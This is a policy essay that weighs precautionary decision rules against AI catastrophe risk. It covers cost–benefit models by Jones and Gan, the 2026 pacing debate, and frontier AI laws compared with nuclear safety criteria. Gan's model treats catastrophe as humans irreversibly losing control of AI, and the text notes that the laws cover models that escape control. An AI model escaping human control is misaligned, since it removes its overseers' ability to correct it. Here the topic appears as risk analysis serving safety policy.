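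4. The threat is realistic, so that nobody has to guard against every disaster that someone can imagine.

Sunstein (2005) sets out an anti-catastrophe principle in *Reconstructing the Precautionary Principle*. When people face catastrophic risks to which they can't assign probabilities, he thinks it makes sense to identify the worst cases and choose the approach that eliminates the worst of them. His 2024 article softens Gardiner's second condition. He argues that regulators should ask how much worse the worst case is than the alternatives, and how much they would lose by avoiding it. They can often answer both questions roughly without knowing any probabilities.

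### A filter and a model release

The filters discussed earlier cost $5 billion and spare a million people a millisievert each. The NRC values preventing a death at about $10 million in 2014 dollars, so the filters would have to prevent about 500 deaths to be worth buying. The highest plausible estimate is about 360. A regulator who uses expected value can therefore reject them without settling the dispute about LNT.

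A regulator who applies maximin and looks only at radiation will buy the filters at any price. But spending $5 billion may also kill people, since poorer societies are less healthy. *The Paralyzing Principle* (Sunstein 2002) cites disputed estimates that a regulation causes one death for every $7 million to $50 million it costs. The lowest figure, about $9 million in 2014 dollars, implies about 550 deaths from the cost of the filters. So the worst case is worse with the filters than without them, and a regulator who applies maximin to all the consequences should reject them too.

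None of Gardiner's first three conditions holds. The evidence limits the range of plausible probabilities, $5 billion is a lot to give up, and a few hundred deaths spread over a million lifetimes is a serious loss but not a catastrophe. For the same reasons, the anti-catastrophe principle does not apply.

Suppose a developer has a model that might help someone cause a pandemic. The developer can publish the weights or keep the model on its own computers behind safeguards. Publishing would bring an extra $10 billion in benefits, but in the worst case it would lead to a pandemic that killed ten million people. At $10 million per death, the loss would be $100 trillion, so publishing is worthwhile only if it raises the probability of the pandemic by less than 1 in 10,000.

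For the filters, the break-even point lies outside the plausible range. For the decision about whether to keep the model hosted, it lies inside the range, because one biologist might put the added chance of catastrophe at 1 in a million and another at 1 in 100. A developer who is 99 percent sure that the first biologist is right should be roughly indifferent. If it is any less sure, it should keep the model hosted.

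| Rule | Buy the $5 billion filters? | Publish the weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | No, at any plausible slope | Only if the added chance of a pandemic is below 1 in 10,000 |
| Maximin | Yes if only radiation counts, no if the cost counts too | No |
| Gardiner's conditions | The rule does not apply | No, if the threat is realistic and hosting keeps most of the benefits |
| Anti-catastrophe principle | The rule does not apply | No, if nobody can assign a probability and hosting is a cheap way to avoid the worst case |

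The rules lead to different decisions when publishing the weights has larger benefits. If publishing were worth $1 trillion, the break-even chance would rise to 1 in 100. Maximin would still forbid it. Gardiner's second condition would fail, so his rule would not apply, and Sunstein would leave the decision to judgement. Keeping one model hosted gives up little, but Sunstein warns that eliminating every worst case from AI would mean losing "extraordinary gains in terms of money, health, safety and more". Gardiner's argument can therefore support a limit on publishing weights without supporting a ban on developing AI.

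Maximin also doesn't help the developer choose if someone might cause a pandemic without the model, because the worst case is then the same whether or not the developer publishes. The rule can justify removing a worst case but not making it less likely, and most AI safeguards only make it less likely.

Buchak (2023), in *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments*, distinguishes people who give extra weight to bad outcomes because they lack sharp probabilities from people who do so because they are averse to risk, even when they know the probabilities. Buchak argues that the second attitude is a better foundation for the precautionary principle. If so, better forecasts of AI catastrophe would not remove the case for caution, because someone who was sure the chance was 1 percent could still give the catastrophe more weight than an expected-value calculation would.

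### Legal arguments for regulating AI

Druzin and colleagues argue that international law already obliges governments to deal with the risk of extinction from AI. Their argument has three main steps:

1. The Rio Declaration of 1992 states that where there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage", a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Treaties and courts have since applied the idea widely, including to public health, so it is now a general principle of law.
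2. Experts disagree about whether AI threatens human existence, but enough of them are worried to meet this test.
3. States have a duty to protect the right to life. Together with the precautionary principle, this duty requires them to regulate AI before the threat is certain.

Under the third step, courts could hear a case because people can already bring human rights complaints against governments. Vanuatu's ambassador, who spoke for small island states in the 1991 climate negotiations, made the argument for not waiting for proof most clearly: "The proof, we fear, will kill us."

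The first step is the most doubtful. According to their own footnotes, a World Trade Organization panel found in 2006 that lawyers were still debating whether the precautionary principle was part of general international law, and at least one scholar thinks it applies only to the environment. Courts have also used it more often to permit cautious rules than to require them. A government that restricts AI could therefore cite it with some confidence, but a citizen suing a government for failing to restrict AI would have a much harder case.

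Druzin and colleagues also want to shift the burden of proof, so that developers could not sell an AI system until they fully understood its potential harms. They mention a 1992 treaty on the north-east Atlantic as a precedent. Countries that wanted to keep the option of dumping certain radioactive wastes at sea had to report studies showing that dumping would not endanger human health. If LNT is correct, no honest study could show that, because every dose carries some risk. A requirement to prove complete safety therefore works as a ban, for AI systems as well as nuclear waste. The Rio wording is more useful because it asks for cost-effective measures, which excludes a $5 billion filter.

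Tokson makes a policy argument instead. He thinks that maximin justifies regulating a new technology that poses a more than trivial risk of catastrophe, and he supported California's SB 1047 as a small step in that direction. This argument is hard to reconcile with his defence of the experts' estimates. If the estimates are reliable, regulators can use expected value and don't need maximin, but if they aren't, he can't use them to show that the risk is more than trivial. He could reply that experts know little more than that the risk is above some low level, which Sunstein calls bounded uncertainty. That would support precautions with a low break-even probability, which may well have included SB 1047's safety requirements.

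### Objections to precautionary rules

Sunstein complained in 2002 that the strong precautionary principle is paralysing because it forbids every option, including doing nothing. Banning nuclear power guards against accidents but exposes people to pollution from coal. He also discusses an American limit on arsenic in drinking water that would cost over $200 million a year and might save as few as six lives or more than 100. By the pessimistic estimate of how much regulatory spending harms health, the limit could also cause almost 30 deaths, so a person who wants to avoid any possible harm can neither adopt it nor reject it.

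In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2014), the philosopher Daniel Steel replies with a consistency requirement. If a version of the principle recommends a precaution, the same version must not also count against it. Someone who accepts a speculative link to 50 cancers as a reason to buy the filters must also accept equally speculative links between the filters' cost and other deaths, so the filters fail the requirement. Taking down the published model would fail if it could lead, by an equally plausible route, to a disaster as bad as a pandemic. It conceivably could, if researchers needed the weights to develop a vaccine in time, but the developer could give those researchers access. A permanent worldwide ban on advanced AI would have more trouble passing, since people might need such systems to survive some other catastrophe.

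The philosopher Martin Peterson (2006) argued in *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent* that the principle contradicts other reasonable requirements, a result that Stewart (2024) explains and extends in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*. Under one version of the principle, we should prefer the option less likely to cause a catastrophe, and treat two options as equally good if they are equally likely to cause one. Suppose two ways of releasing a model carry the same chance of a pandemic, but one also leads to more fraud. The principle makes them equally good, but anyone who thinks that a lower chance of a bad outcome is better, other things being equal, has to prefer the one with less fraud.

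Dropping the second part and using ordinary reasons to break ties would still leave a problem. Peterson has another result for a version without that part, in which avoiding catastrophe still has absolute priority. That version conflicts with the idea that a large enough benefit can outweigh a small enough increase in the chance of disaster, as in Novella's fusion experiment with its one-in-a-trillion risk.

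Some philosophers, such as Thomas Boyer-Kassem, replied that Peterson's proof assumes people can compare all the probabilities and values involved, which they can't do in the cases that matter most. Stewart shows that versions of the contradiction survive without that assumption. But principles like Steel's largely avoid the problem because they don't rank every pair of options by their chance of catastrophe. The theorems are a good reason to reject an absolute priority for avoiding catastrophe, but a weak reason to reject Gardiner's and Sunstein's rules, which apply only when the other benefits are modest.

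Expected value also has an awkward case, known as Pascal's mugging. In a dialogue by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009), a stranger with no weapon asks Pascal for his wallet and promises an enormous reward the next day. Suppose the stranger promises to save 10^20 lives, and Pascal thinks there is one chance in a trillion that this is true. The expected benefit is 100 million lives, so by expected value he should hand over the wallet. If he hesitates, the stranger can promise to save more lives. Weitzman's dismal theorem has a similar problem.

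One answer is to ignore probabilities below some cut-off, but this can miss a large risk made up of many small ones. If 1,000 companies each add a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe, each chance might fall below the cut-off although together they come to about 1 in 1,000. Defenders of LNT object to ignoring small sources of radiation for the same reason. Another answer is to treat a promise as less believable the larger it is, so that the stranger gains nothing by promising more.

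Estimates of the risk from AI are not small enough to justify describing all of AI safety as a Pascal's mugging, as critics sometimes do. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38 percent by 2100 is about 1 in 20,000 a year. That is half the NRC's benchmark for core damage at one reactor, an accident that would kill far fewer people.

The objection has more force against individual precautions. Suppose an extra audit of a model lowers the chance of extinction by one in a billion. If we count only people now alive, the audit saves about eight expected lives and is worth perhaps $80 million. If we also count the 100 trillion possible future people, it saves 100,000 and is worth about $1 trillion. No one could measure a reduction that small, so an advocate who counts future people could justify almost any audit by asserting one. An advocate who counts only the living would have to claim a reduction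 large enough to debate.

### Pricing disasters that have not happened

Carpenter and colleagues want insurers to estimate the risk of disasters described in written stories. They sort possible disasters into those that have happened, those that someone has imagined, and those that nobody has thought of. Each new story is meant to move a disaster from the third group to the second. The insurers' underwriters would also update their estimates for kinds of disaster that have already occurred. An agency would then multiply each disaster's probability by its cost, add up the results, and publish the total with the story.

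In one example, a terrorist uses AI to find a nerve agent that is cheap to make, gains access to a school or company laboratory, and makes five vials. On a winter morning, when nobody notices gloves and a mask, he leaves traces in twenty New York subway cars. About 5,000 people ride in them before the authorities close the system.

Invented figures show what the procedure adds. Suppose past AI-assisted cyberattacks cost $2 billion a year. Underwriters give the subway attack a yearly chance of 1 in 500 and a cost of $50 billion, which adds $100 million a year. They give an engineered pandemic a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 and a cost of $10 trillion, which adds $10 billion. The total is $12.1 billion a year, about six times the estimate from past losses alone. But if the chance of the pandemic is really 1 in 10,000, the total is only $3.1 billion, so the answer still depends mostly on the least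 certain number.

Carpenter and colleagues assume that the underwriters' errors average out to zero. This seems optimistic, since underwriters who read the same frightening story may all overestimate the risk, much as copies of one AI model make the same mistake. The paper recommends keeping the people who write the stories separate from those who price them.

The American terrorism-insurance exercise is also only a partial precedent. Insurers were asked mainly to estimate how much they would lose, which is comparatively easy because they know which buildings they cover. The dispute about AI is mostly about how likely a disaster is.

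A detailed story may be more useful for comparing precautions. An underwriter who can't say whether the chance of the subway attack is 1 in 500 or 1 in 50,000 might still judge that stricter control of laboratories would halve it. Regulators could then rank precautions by how much they reduce the risk for a given cost, though they would still have to decide how many to adopt.

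## What slowing AI costs and how much risk would justify it

Of the precautions under discussion, slowing AI down altogether would require the greatest sacrifice. Critics of low-dose rules say that caution also does harm, above all through deaths from the coal and gas that replaced nuclear power. Opponents of slowing AI make the same argument, saying that it would delay benefits, lose a lead to rivals, and leave in place other dangers that AI might have reduced.

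### The costs claimed for delay

When Andreessen says that slowing AI will cause deaths, he assumes that AI will save many lives. The evidence for this is promising but indirect. Researchers already use AI to predict the shapes of proteins, search for drugs and read medical images. But a new drug usually needs years of trials, and most drugs that enter trials fail. If AI found candidates faster but didn't find better ones, much of that wait would remain.

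The hopes for economic growth are larger still. The economist Charles Jones considers growth of 10 percent a year, which he describes as giving AI the benefit of the doubt. The United States has averaged 2 percent for 150 years. In a standard model of growth, reaching 10 percent would require the number of researchers to rise at least five times as fast as it does now, which is conceivable only if AI does much of the research.

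Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has described the danger of America losing its lead in AI. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes him as saying that China is second only to America in AI abilities and that "AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies me." He profits from American companies staying ahead, but in the same essay he names AI companies as the next source of risk, so he doesn't treat their lead as purely good.

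It is uncertain how long a delay would have to be to lose that lead. According to Gan, the AI Futures Project, an AI forecasting group, puts the leading country four to eight months ahead and thinks the closest rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. If so, a pause of a few months would shorten the lead but not end it.

AI might also protect people from other catastrophes, for example by speeding up vaccines against an engineered virus. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) cites work suggesting that faster growth might carry humanity through a dangerous period sooner. But delaying AI by one year would add little exposure to these other dangers. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the superforecasters' median chance of extinction by 2100 was 1 percent from all causes and 0.38 percent from AI. Subtracting medians isn't strictly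 valid, but the difference suggests about 0.6 percent from everything else, or less than 0.01 percent a year. The specialists' figures, 6 percent and 3 percent, suggest about 0.04 percent a year.

### Jones's model of growth and extinction

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, a paper that he published in a journal the following year, asks how much risk of extinction people should accept in exchange for faster growth. In his first model, AI makes consumption grow by 10 percent for each year that people use it, and each year of use carries a fixed chance of killing everyone. People should keep using it as long as

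yearly chance of extinction × value of a year of life < yearly growth

American estimates put the value of a year of life at about $250,000, and consumption per person is about $40,000, so a year of life is worth about six years of consumption. If using AI carries a 1 percent yearly chance of extinction, the risk is equivalent to losing 6 percent of consumption. AI adds 10 percent, so people should use it. If the chance is 2 percent, the equivalent loss is 12 percent and they should stop at once.

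In the 1 percent case, people should continue until a year of life is worth ten years of consumption. A year of life becomes worth more as people get richer, because extra goods matter less to them and being alive to enjoy what they have matters more. The speed of this rise depends on a number economists call gamma. If consumption doubles, an extra unit is worth half as much when gamma is 1, a quarter as much when it is 2, and an eighth as much when it is 3. Weitzman's argument about climate change used a gamma of 2.

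With a gamma of 1, people should use AI for 40 years, which makes consumption 55 times larger but carries a one-in-three chance that everyone dies. By comparison, American output per person doubled over the past 40 years, according to SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute. With a gamma of 2, people should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57 percent richer and have run a 4 percent risk. With a gamma of 3, they should stop after about two and a half years, having run a 2 percent risk.

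This is because a gamma above 1 puts a ceiling on how good life can be. If gamma is 2 and a year of life today is worth six units of wellbeing, the formula gives a maximum of seven units a year, even with infinite wealth. Someone who gambles their life for unlimited riches risks six units a year to gain at most one.

Jones's second model replaces the yearly risk with a one-time risk. People either adopt AI, with some chance that it kills everyone immediately, or do without it forever. The table shows the highest chance of extinction they should accept.

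| Gamma | Growth of 10 percent | Unlimited consumption at once | Growth of 10 percent and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35 percent | 93 percent | 57 percent |
| 2 | 4.9 percent | 7.1 percent | 29 percent |
| 3 | 1.9 percent | 2.6 percent | 26.5 percent |

The last column assumes that AI cuts the yearly death rate from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, which doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. Longer life raises the acceptable risk much more than wealth does, because the value of extra years doesn't shrink as people get richer and because it makes little difference to an individual whether they die of cancer or from AI.

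Giving more weight to the distant future can lower or raise the acceptable risk. With a gamma of 2 and unlimited consumption, giving it much more weight lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1 to 3.1 percent if AI does nothing for health. If AI halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises from 30 to 91 percent, because every later generation also lives longer.

These figures are easy to misuse. Jones says that the yearly risks of 1 and 2 percent are "completely made up", and the halved death rate is a scenario rather than a forecast. The second model also compares adopting AI now with never adopting it, so someone who accepts a 29 percent risk on those terms should still prefer to wait a year if waiting would cut it to 20 percent. Jones acknowledges that delay may be best while people can still lower the risk.

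In his later paper he assumes that people will build AI anyway and asks how much they should spend on making it safer. At the usual value of $10 million per life, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year of American output per head. In his main example, the risk is 1 percent over ten years, and spending could remove at most half of it. Spending a year's output would remove half of the removable part. The best policy is then to spend 15.8 percent of output every year, which lowers the risk to 0.67 percent.

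Jones reran the model ten million times with different assumptions. The right amount to spend averaged 8.1 percent of output, but it was zero in a third of the runs, typically because the risk was tiny or the spending achieved little. Stanford GSB (2026), the business school where he teaches, reports his view that the United States should probably spend at least 1 percent of its output, or more than $310 billion a year. This estimate doesn't count future generations.

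The weak point in Jones's analysis is the assumed figure for how much safety the money would buy, which nobody has measured. Proposals to slow AI down to give safety research more time have the same problem, because nobody has measured how much safety the extra time would add.

### The pacing debate of 2026

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei argued that slowing progress in AI's abilities could give researchers "a year or two", in Gan's summary, to work on controlling, understanding and testing AI systems. According to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (September 2026), he proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace across the industry and then cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to admitting the evaluators without waiting for other companies, and Sam Altman promised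 that OpenAI would do the same.

In an earlier essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei complained that politics moves far more slowly than AI. He observed that in four years models went from barely producing a line of working code to producing most of the code at major AI companies. Delay would therefore give legislators as well as researchers time to catch up. Koh and Sanguanmoo find that the idea of buying time is widespread among the leading developers. They suggest that harms may be harder to reduce once a technology has reached a large scale, which would make restraint more useful early than late.

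The AI Futures Project published more specific options in August 2026. As Gan describes them, a regulator could:

- pause improvements to the most advanced models and use all computing power to serve customers;
- reserve minimum shares of computing power for customers and published safety research, such as 70 and 25 percent;
- make companies do AI research with models that are, for example, nine months old;
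- cap the existential risk that each company may create, at 1 percent a month for example, with outside assessors judging it.

The last option is a fairly loose cap on risk. A company at the cap for a year would run an 11 percent risk, more than a thousand times the NRC's benchmark for core damage at one reactor. Three companies at the cap would together run a risk of about 30 percent. The cap looks strict only to someone who thinks the risk without it would be much higher, as the AI Futures Project does.

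Opponents of slowing AI have different reasons. President Trump vowed never to "stifle" it (*Trump vows to never ‘stifle’ AI as leading executives urge caution*, Associated Press, September 2026). Mark Zuckerberg took a milder view, implying that the industry didn't need a general slowdown and citing Meta's decision to delay one model (*Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, ETV Bharat, September 2026). His approach leaves each company to decide when the danger is great enough to justify a delay.

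Bostrom made a more careful case in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), comparing building very powerful AI to a risky operation on a patient who will otherwise die. Without large medical advances, everyone alive today will eventually die, so even a high chance of catastrophe may be worth accepting for their sake. But he often favours moving quickly to powerful AI, then pausing briefly before using it fully.

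### Gan's model of a ceiling and a deadline

The proposals are meant to limit both the danger and the delay. Gan's paper uses a model to examine whether a regulator can do both. The model begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when it outperforms top human experts at almost every mental task. At full speed, this takes 18 months. One developer divides its computing power among customers, research to make AI more capable, and safety research.

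In the model, each month carries some chance of catastrophe, meaning that humans irreversibly lose control of AI. Part of the risk comes from running the current AI system and part from building a stronger one. Slowing down prolongs the first risk and spreads the second over more months without reducing its total. Delay therefore makes people safer mainly through safety research, whose accumulated findings make every later system less dangerous.

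The regulator caps the monthly chance of catastrophe at the equivalent of about 1.6 percent for each of three companies. It also requires that no stage of AI development arrive more than 12 months late, a limit that represents the lead over a rival. It must commit to both limits before knowing how productive safety research is.

Gan's reasoning about whether this is possible goes roughly as follows:

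1. Without any safety research, running the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows. Researchers have to halve the danger almost six times.
2. At the assumed productivity, each halving takes 2.9 months even if the developer uses all its computing power for safety research. The whole task takes at least 17.2 months.
3. The developer has 30 months, the usual 18 plus the 12 that the deadline allows.
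4. If safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as assumed, the task takes more than 30 months, and no rule can keep both promises.

A real plan also has to leave some computing power for building the models. In Gan's plan, the developer spends the first year entirely on safety research. Its computing power doubles every six months, so after that year it can repeat the original development path with an eighth of its computing power instead of half. It spends the rest on safety research, and customers get nothing until month 30. The plan works if safety research is at least 69 percent as productive as assumed.

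At that productivity, Gan's plan leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe. At the higher productivity used in the main scenario, the plan would leave a 2 percent chance, compared with 75 percent at full speed. Customers lose 13 percent of the value of five years of AI services. They lose everything in the first two years, but those years account for only about a fourteenth of the five-year total because AI improves so much later.

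If the regulator could be sure that safety research is at least as productive as assumed, the developer could spend seven and a half months on safety research alone. The risk would again be 8 percent, and customers would lose less, at 4.1 percent of the five-year value. Evidence about how well safety research works would therefore be very valuable to customers as well as regulators.

Gan calls the scenario's magnitudes "judgments, not estimates". The 75 percent comes from the AI Futures Project, as does the judgment that a system of outside risk assessments would cut it to 40 percent. Gan treated that system as a 12-month pause and set the productivity of safety research so that the pause would produce the 40 percent. The model can't show that a pause would make AI safer, because that assumption is built into it.

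The paper also reruns the scenario with a full-speed risk of 25, 10 and 5 percent. The required productivity stays the same each time, at 57 percent for any plan at all and 69 percent for Gan's. This is only limited reassurance, because the ceiling falls along with the risk. At a full-speed risk of 5 percent, the ceiling for all three companies together is about 0.18 percent a month, down from the original 4.9 percent. If full-speed development took 36 months instead of 18, customers would lose 43 percent of their five-year services under Gan's plan.

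If safety research achieves nothing, some ways of slowing down raise the chance of catastrophe. Limiting the share of computing power for capability research, as the minimum shares would do, raises it by about 5 percentage points because developers spend longer running dangerous models. Making developers use older models for research raises it by about 17 points. A year's pause at the beginning lowers it by about 5 points, since computing power keeps growing during the pause and the developer later passes through the most dangerous stages faster. The same pause at month 15 raises it by about 8 points. The early pause would help less, or not at all, if catching up quickly were itself especially dangerous.

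The model assumes that developers obey and that assessors can measure the monthly chance of catastrophe. Neither assumption is close to true today. The model also represents the rival only as the 12-month deadline.

### The break-even risk for a year's delay

We can use Jones's values to estimate how much safer a year's delay would have to make AI to be justified. Suppose 8 billion people are alive, 1 percent of them die each year, and advanced AI would halve that rate. A year's delay would then lead to 40 million more deaths. Doctors would adopt new treatments gradually, but a delay would push back the whole process by a year, so the eventual number of additional deaths would be similar.

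Extinction would kill all 8 billion people alive today. If only their lives count, and all count equally, the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 0.5 percentage points (40 million divided by 8 billion).

Other assumptions raise or lower this figure. If AI also raises growth from 2 to 10 percent, the break-even figure rises to about 0.7 points with a gamma of 2, and to about 1.1 with a gamma of 1, discounting future years at 1 percent. If AI ended nearly all deaths, as Bostrom hopes it might, the delay would result in 80 million deaths and the break-even figure would be about 1 point before counting growth. But most people who die in a given year are old. If they would otherwise have lived 15 more years, compared with 45 for the average person, counting years of life instead of lives lowers the figure from 0.5 to about 0.17.

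Forty million deaths would be far more than any plausible toll from low-dose radiation rules. If the hopes for AI's medical benefits are even partly right, the premise that caution itself does harm is at least as true of AI as of radiation.

Counting future generations strengthens the case for delay, because they would lose everything to extinction and little to a year's delay. In one version of his spending model, Jones counts one future generation as large as the present one and values each of its lives at twice the remaining life of an average adult today. This triples what extinction would destroy, so the break-even point falls to about 0.17 points. With the 100 trillion future people from the earlier example, the break-even point falls to about one in 2.5 million. If the delay also eliminated a whole year of future births, it would still be about 1.4 in a million.

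The next table shows what share of the risk a year's delay would have to remove to be justified, using the 0.5 points as a starting point and four of the earlier estimates.

| Chance of catastrophe without a delay | Counting people alive today | Adding one future generation | Adding 100 trillion future people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent (worried forecasters) | 2.5 percent | 0.8 percent | Under 0.001 percent |
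| 5 percent (AI researchers) | 10 percent | 3.3 percent | Under 0.001 percent |
| 0.38 percent (superforecasters) | More than all of it | 44 percent | 0.01 percent |
| 0.12 percent (sceptics) | More than all of it | More than all of it | 0.03 percent |

Someone who accepts the researchers' 5 percent and cares only about people now alive should support a year's delay if it would remove a tenth of the danger. Under Gan's assumption about pauses, a year would remove nearly two-thirds, lowering the risk from 5 percent to about 2. A superforecaster who also cares only about people now alive should oppose the delay even if it made AI perfectly safe. The reductions required in the last column are so small that a delay would be justified on almost any estimate, but, as with the audit discussed earlier, nobody could check whether it had achieved them.

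The calculation also assumes that everyone slows down together. Suppose only American companies do, and this lowers the risk of catastrophe from 5 percent to 2 percent. If the delay has a 10 percent chance of letting a less careful rival take the lead, and the rival's systems are 20 percentage points more likely to cause a catastrophe, the delay adds 2 points of risk and removes 3. The net reduction of 1 point still exceeds the 0.5 needed. If the chance of losing the lead is 15 percent, the added risk cancels the reduction.

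## Default rules aimed at every exposure or at dangerous thresholds

So far, legislators have asked AI developers to take extra precautions with their most powerful models, not to slow down. These are threshold rules, which require little below some line and a great deal above it. ALARA is an exposure rule. It requires reducing the risk from every source, however small, and American nuclear operators came to apply it with no sensible stopping point. The NRC's proposed graded approach would move radiation protection closer to a threshold rule.

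### A small model and a frontier model

Suppose a hospital group trains a small model to summarise patients' notes, using 10^23 arithmetic operations. A large company trains a frontier model, one of the most capable in the world, using 10^27, or 10,000 times as many.

| Model | Exposure rule | Threshold rule |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital's small model | Test for every kind of harm, including help with weapons, and add safeguards as long as any would reduce risk | No special duties beyond ordinary medical and privacy law |
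| Frontier model | The same, with no point at which the work is finished | Test for a list of dangerous abilities, and if the model has them, add strong safeguards or don't release it |

If testing whether a model can help with weapons costs $2 million, five frontier developers would spend $10 million, while a thousand developers like the hospital would spend $2 billion looking for abilities their models almost certainly lack.

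Which design is better depends on how risk grows with ability. Under a rule like LNT, each of the thousand small models would carry a thousandth of one frontier model's risk of helping to cause a pandemic, so together they would be as dangerous as that model. But a model that provides less information than a library book adds almost nothing to what a terrorist could already do. The uplift studies fit this, since only a later one found that a model helped substantially. A threshold is therefore a more plausible assumption for AI and biological weapons than for radiation.

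Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, compare thresholds based on computing power, a model's abilities and risk itself. Computing power is easy to measure, even before training, but it is a poor guide to danger. Tests of a model's abilities are a better guide. A limit on risk, such as the chance that criminals use a model to do a given amount of damage, is the most principled, but it requires estimates that nobody can yet make reliably. The paper proposes using computing power to select models for scrutiny, abilities to trigger safeguards, and risk limits to help set the ability thresholds.

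### What the rules require

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. The text, reproduced in AGORA's database entry *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), places most duties on companies that train models with more than 10^26 operations and have yearly revenue above $500 million. Brookings, a Washington think tank, estimates that five to eight companies meet these conditions. Each must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also summarise its assessment of those risks. Each company chooses its own risk thresholds, and the law does not forbid it to release a dangerous model. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, less than 0.2 percent of a covered company's yearly revenue.

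New York's RAISE Act originally went further, prohibiting the release of a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm" and requiring yearly outside audits. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it. According to *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, she objected that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, reports that the amendments of March 2026 dropped the prohibition and the audits. They also adopted California's main definitions and cut the maximum fine for repeat violations from $30 million to $3 million. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

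The European Union's AI Act uses a lower threshold of 10^25 operations. Developers can show compliance by signing a code of practice, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes as a voluntary tool. The code's fourth commitment, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, has signatories set their own criteria for acceptable risk and then decide whether to proceed. The law firm BCLP says signatories must reassess their risks at least every 12 months and send the EU's AI Office a report before putting a model on the market.

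### Fifty deaths and eight billion

Companies also have their own policies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined those of 12 developers. Only a few of these policies define severe harm in numbers.

| Rule | Deaths or injuries | Damage | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | "Foreseeable and material" |
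| Original RAISE Act | 100 or more | At least $1 billion | "Unreasonable" |
| xAI | More than 100 deaths | Over $1 billion | None |
| OpenAI | Thousands | Hundreds of billions of dollars | None |
| EU code | Developer sets the criteria | Developer sets the criteria | Developer sets the criteria |

The two American laws count only harm from a single incident, and only if the model helped make certain weapons, committed serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or escaped control.

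Extinction would kill 160 million times as many people as California's figure of 50. The low figure is a sensible trigger, because any model that could kill everyone could also kill 51 people. But a company that finds a material risk of 51 deaths has roughly the same duties as one that finds a material risk of extinction. British safety regulators avoid treating the two alike by requiring larger accidents to be rarer. Extending their limit for industrial accidents to eight billion deaths would allow extinction only once in 800 billion years, and no developer could show that its model met that limit. A second, higher threshold would be more practical. For example, a developer might need outside approval before releasing a model that could kill a million people.

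### British nuclear criteria applied to AI

Koessler and colleagues report that British nuclear regulators treat a yearly risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant and as broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between those figures, the operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", the British counterpart of ALARA. The operator can usually stop when the cost of a further reduction would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit.

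The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) says the operator has to make the case for its own plant. Risktec's *The new safety assessment principles*, a consultancy's account of changes in the 2000s, explains that all the numbers except the legal limits are targets to meet as far as reasonably practicable. EDF Energy's *Pre-Construction Safety Report*, written for a proposed reactor, treats reaching the lower figure as important support for the operator's case, but not as the whole of it.

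The forecasts of AI catastrophe by 2100 can be converted into average yearly risks and compared with these criteria.

| Forecasters | Chance by 2100 | Average yearly risk | British category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worried group | 20 percent | 1 in 350 | Unacceptable |
| AI specialists in the 2022 tournament | 3 percent | 1 in 2,600 | Unacceptable |
| Superforecasters | 0.38 percent | 1 in 20,000 | Reduce as far as reasonably practicable |
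| Sceptics | 0.12 percent | 1 in 64,000 | Reduce as far as reasonably practicable |

The comparison is rough because the British figures apply to one plant and the forecasts to a whole industry, and some of the forecasts include permanent disasters that people would survive. But even if five companies shared the sceptics' figure equally, each would create a risk of about 1 in 320,000 a year, about three times the broadly acceptable level. Anyone who believes the sceptics and accepts the British criteria should therefore want developers to reduce the risk until the cost of reducing it further is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

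### Why developers seldom state a probability

None of the 12 companies that Stelling and colleagues examined says what probability of severe harm it would accept. They have good reasons. Koessler and colleagues point out that there have been few incidents to learn from and nobody understands well why AI systems fail. Companies know what their models can do, but governments know more about terrorists and society's weak points, so neither has all the information.

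Choosing an acceptable level of risk would be hard even with good estimates. Regulators in various industries and countries accept yearly probabilities ranging from one in a million to one in 100 billion for an accident that kills 1,000 people. A company also has little to gain from announcing that it accepts some chance of killing thousands of people. If it had to meet a numerical limit, it would have an incentive to produce low estimates.

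Leaving out the probability is also a problem, because an ability threshold then has no clear connection to danger. A limit on risk could supply that connection. In the invented example of a biological attack used earlier, an attacker had a one-in-1,000 chance of success, which assumed a 10 percent chance of acquiring the necessary knowledge. If someone makes a serious attempt every ten years, the chance of a successful attack is 1 in 10,000 a year. If regulators allow a new model to add no more than another 1 in 10,000, it can raise the chance of acquiring the knowledge from 10 percent to at most 20 percent. If attempts happen every year, the model can raise it only to 11 percent. Developers can test whether a model stays within the limit by giving it to novices and measuring how many master the relevant material.

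The ability threshold is therefore only as reliable as the guess about how often people attempt attacks. Koessler and colleagues recommend that, until estimates improve, limits on risk should inform decisions but not determine them. This seems right, but a published guess would still be better than none, because outsiders could dispute it.

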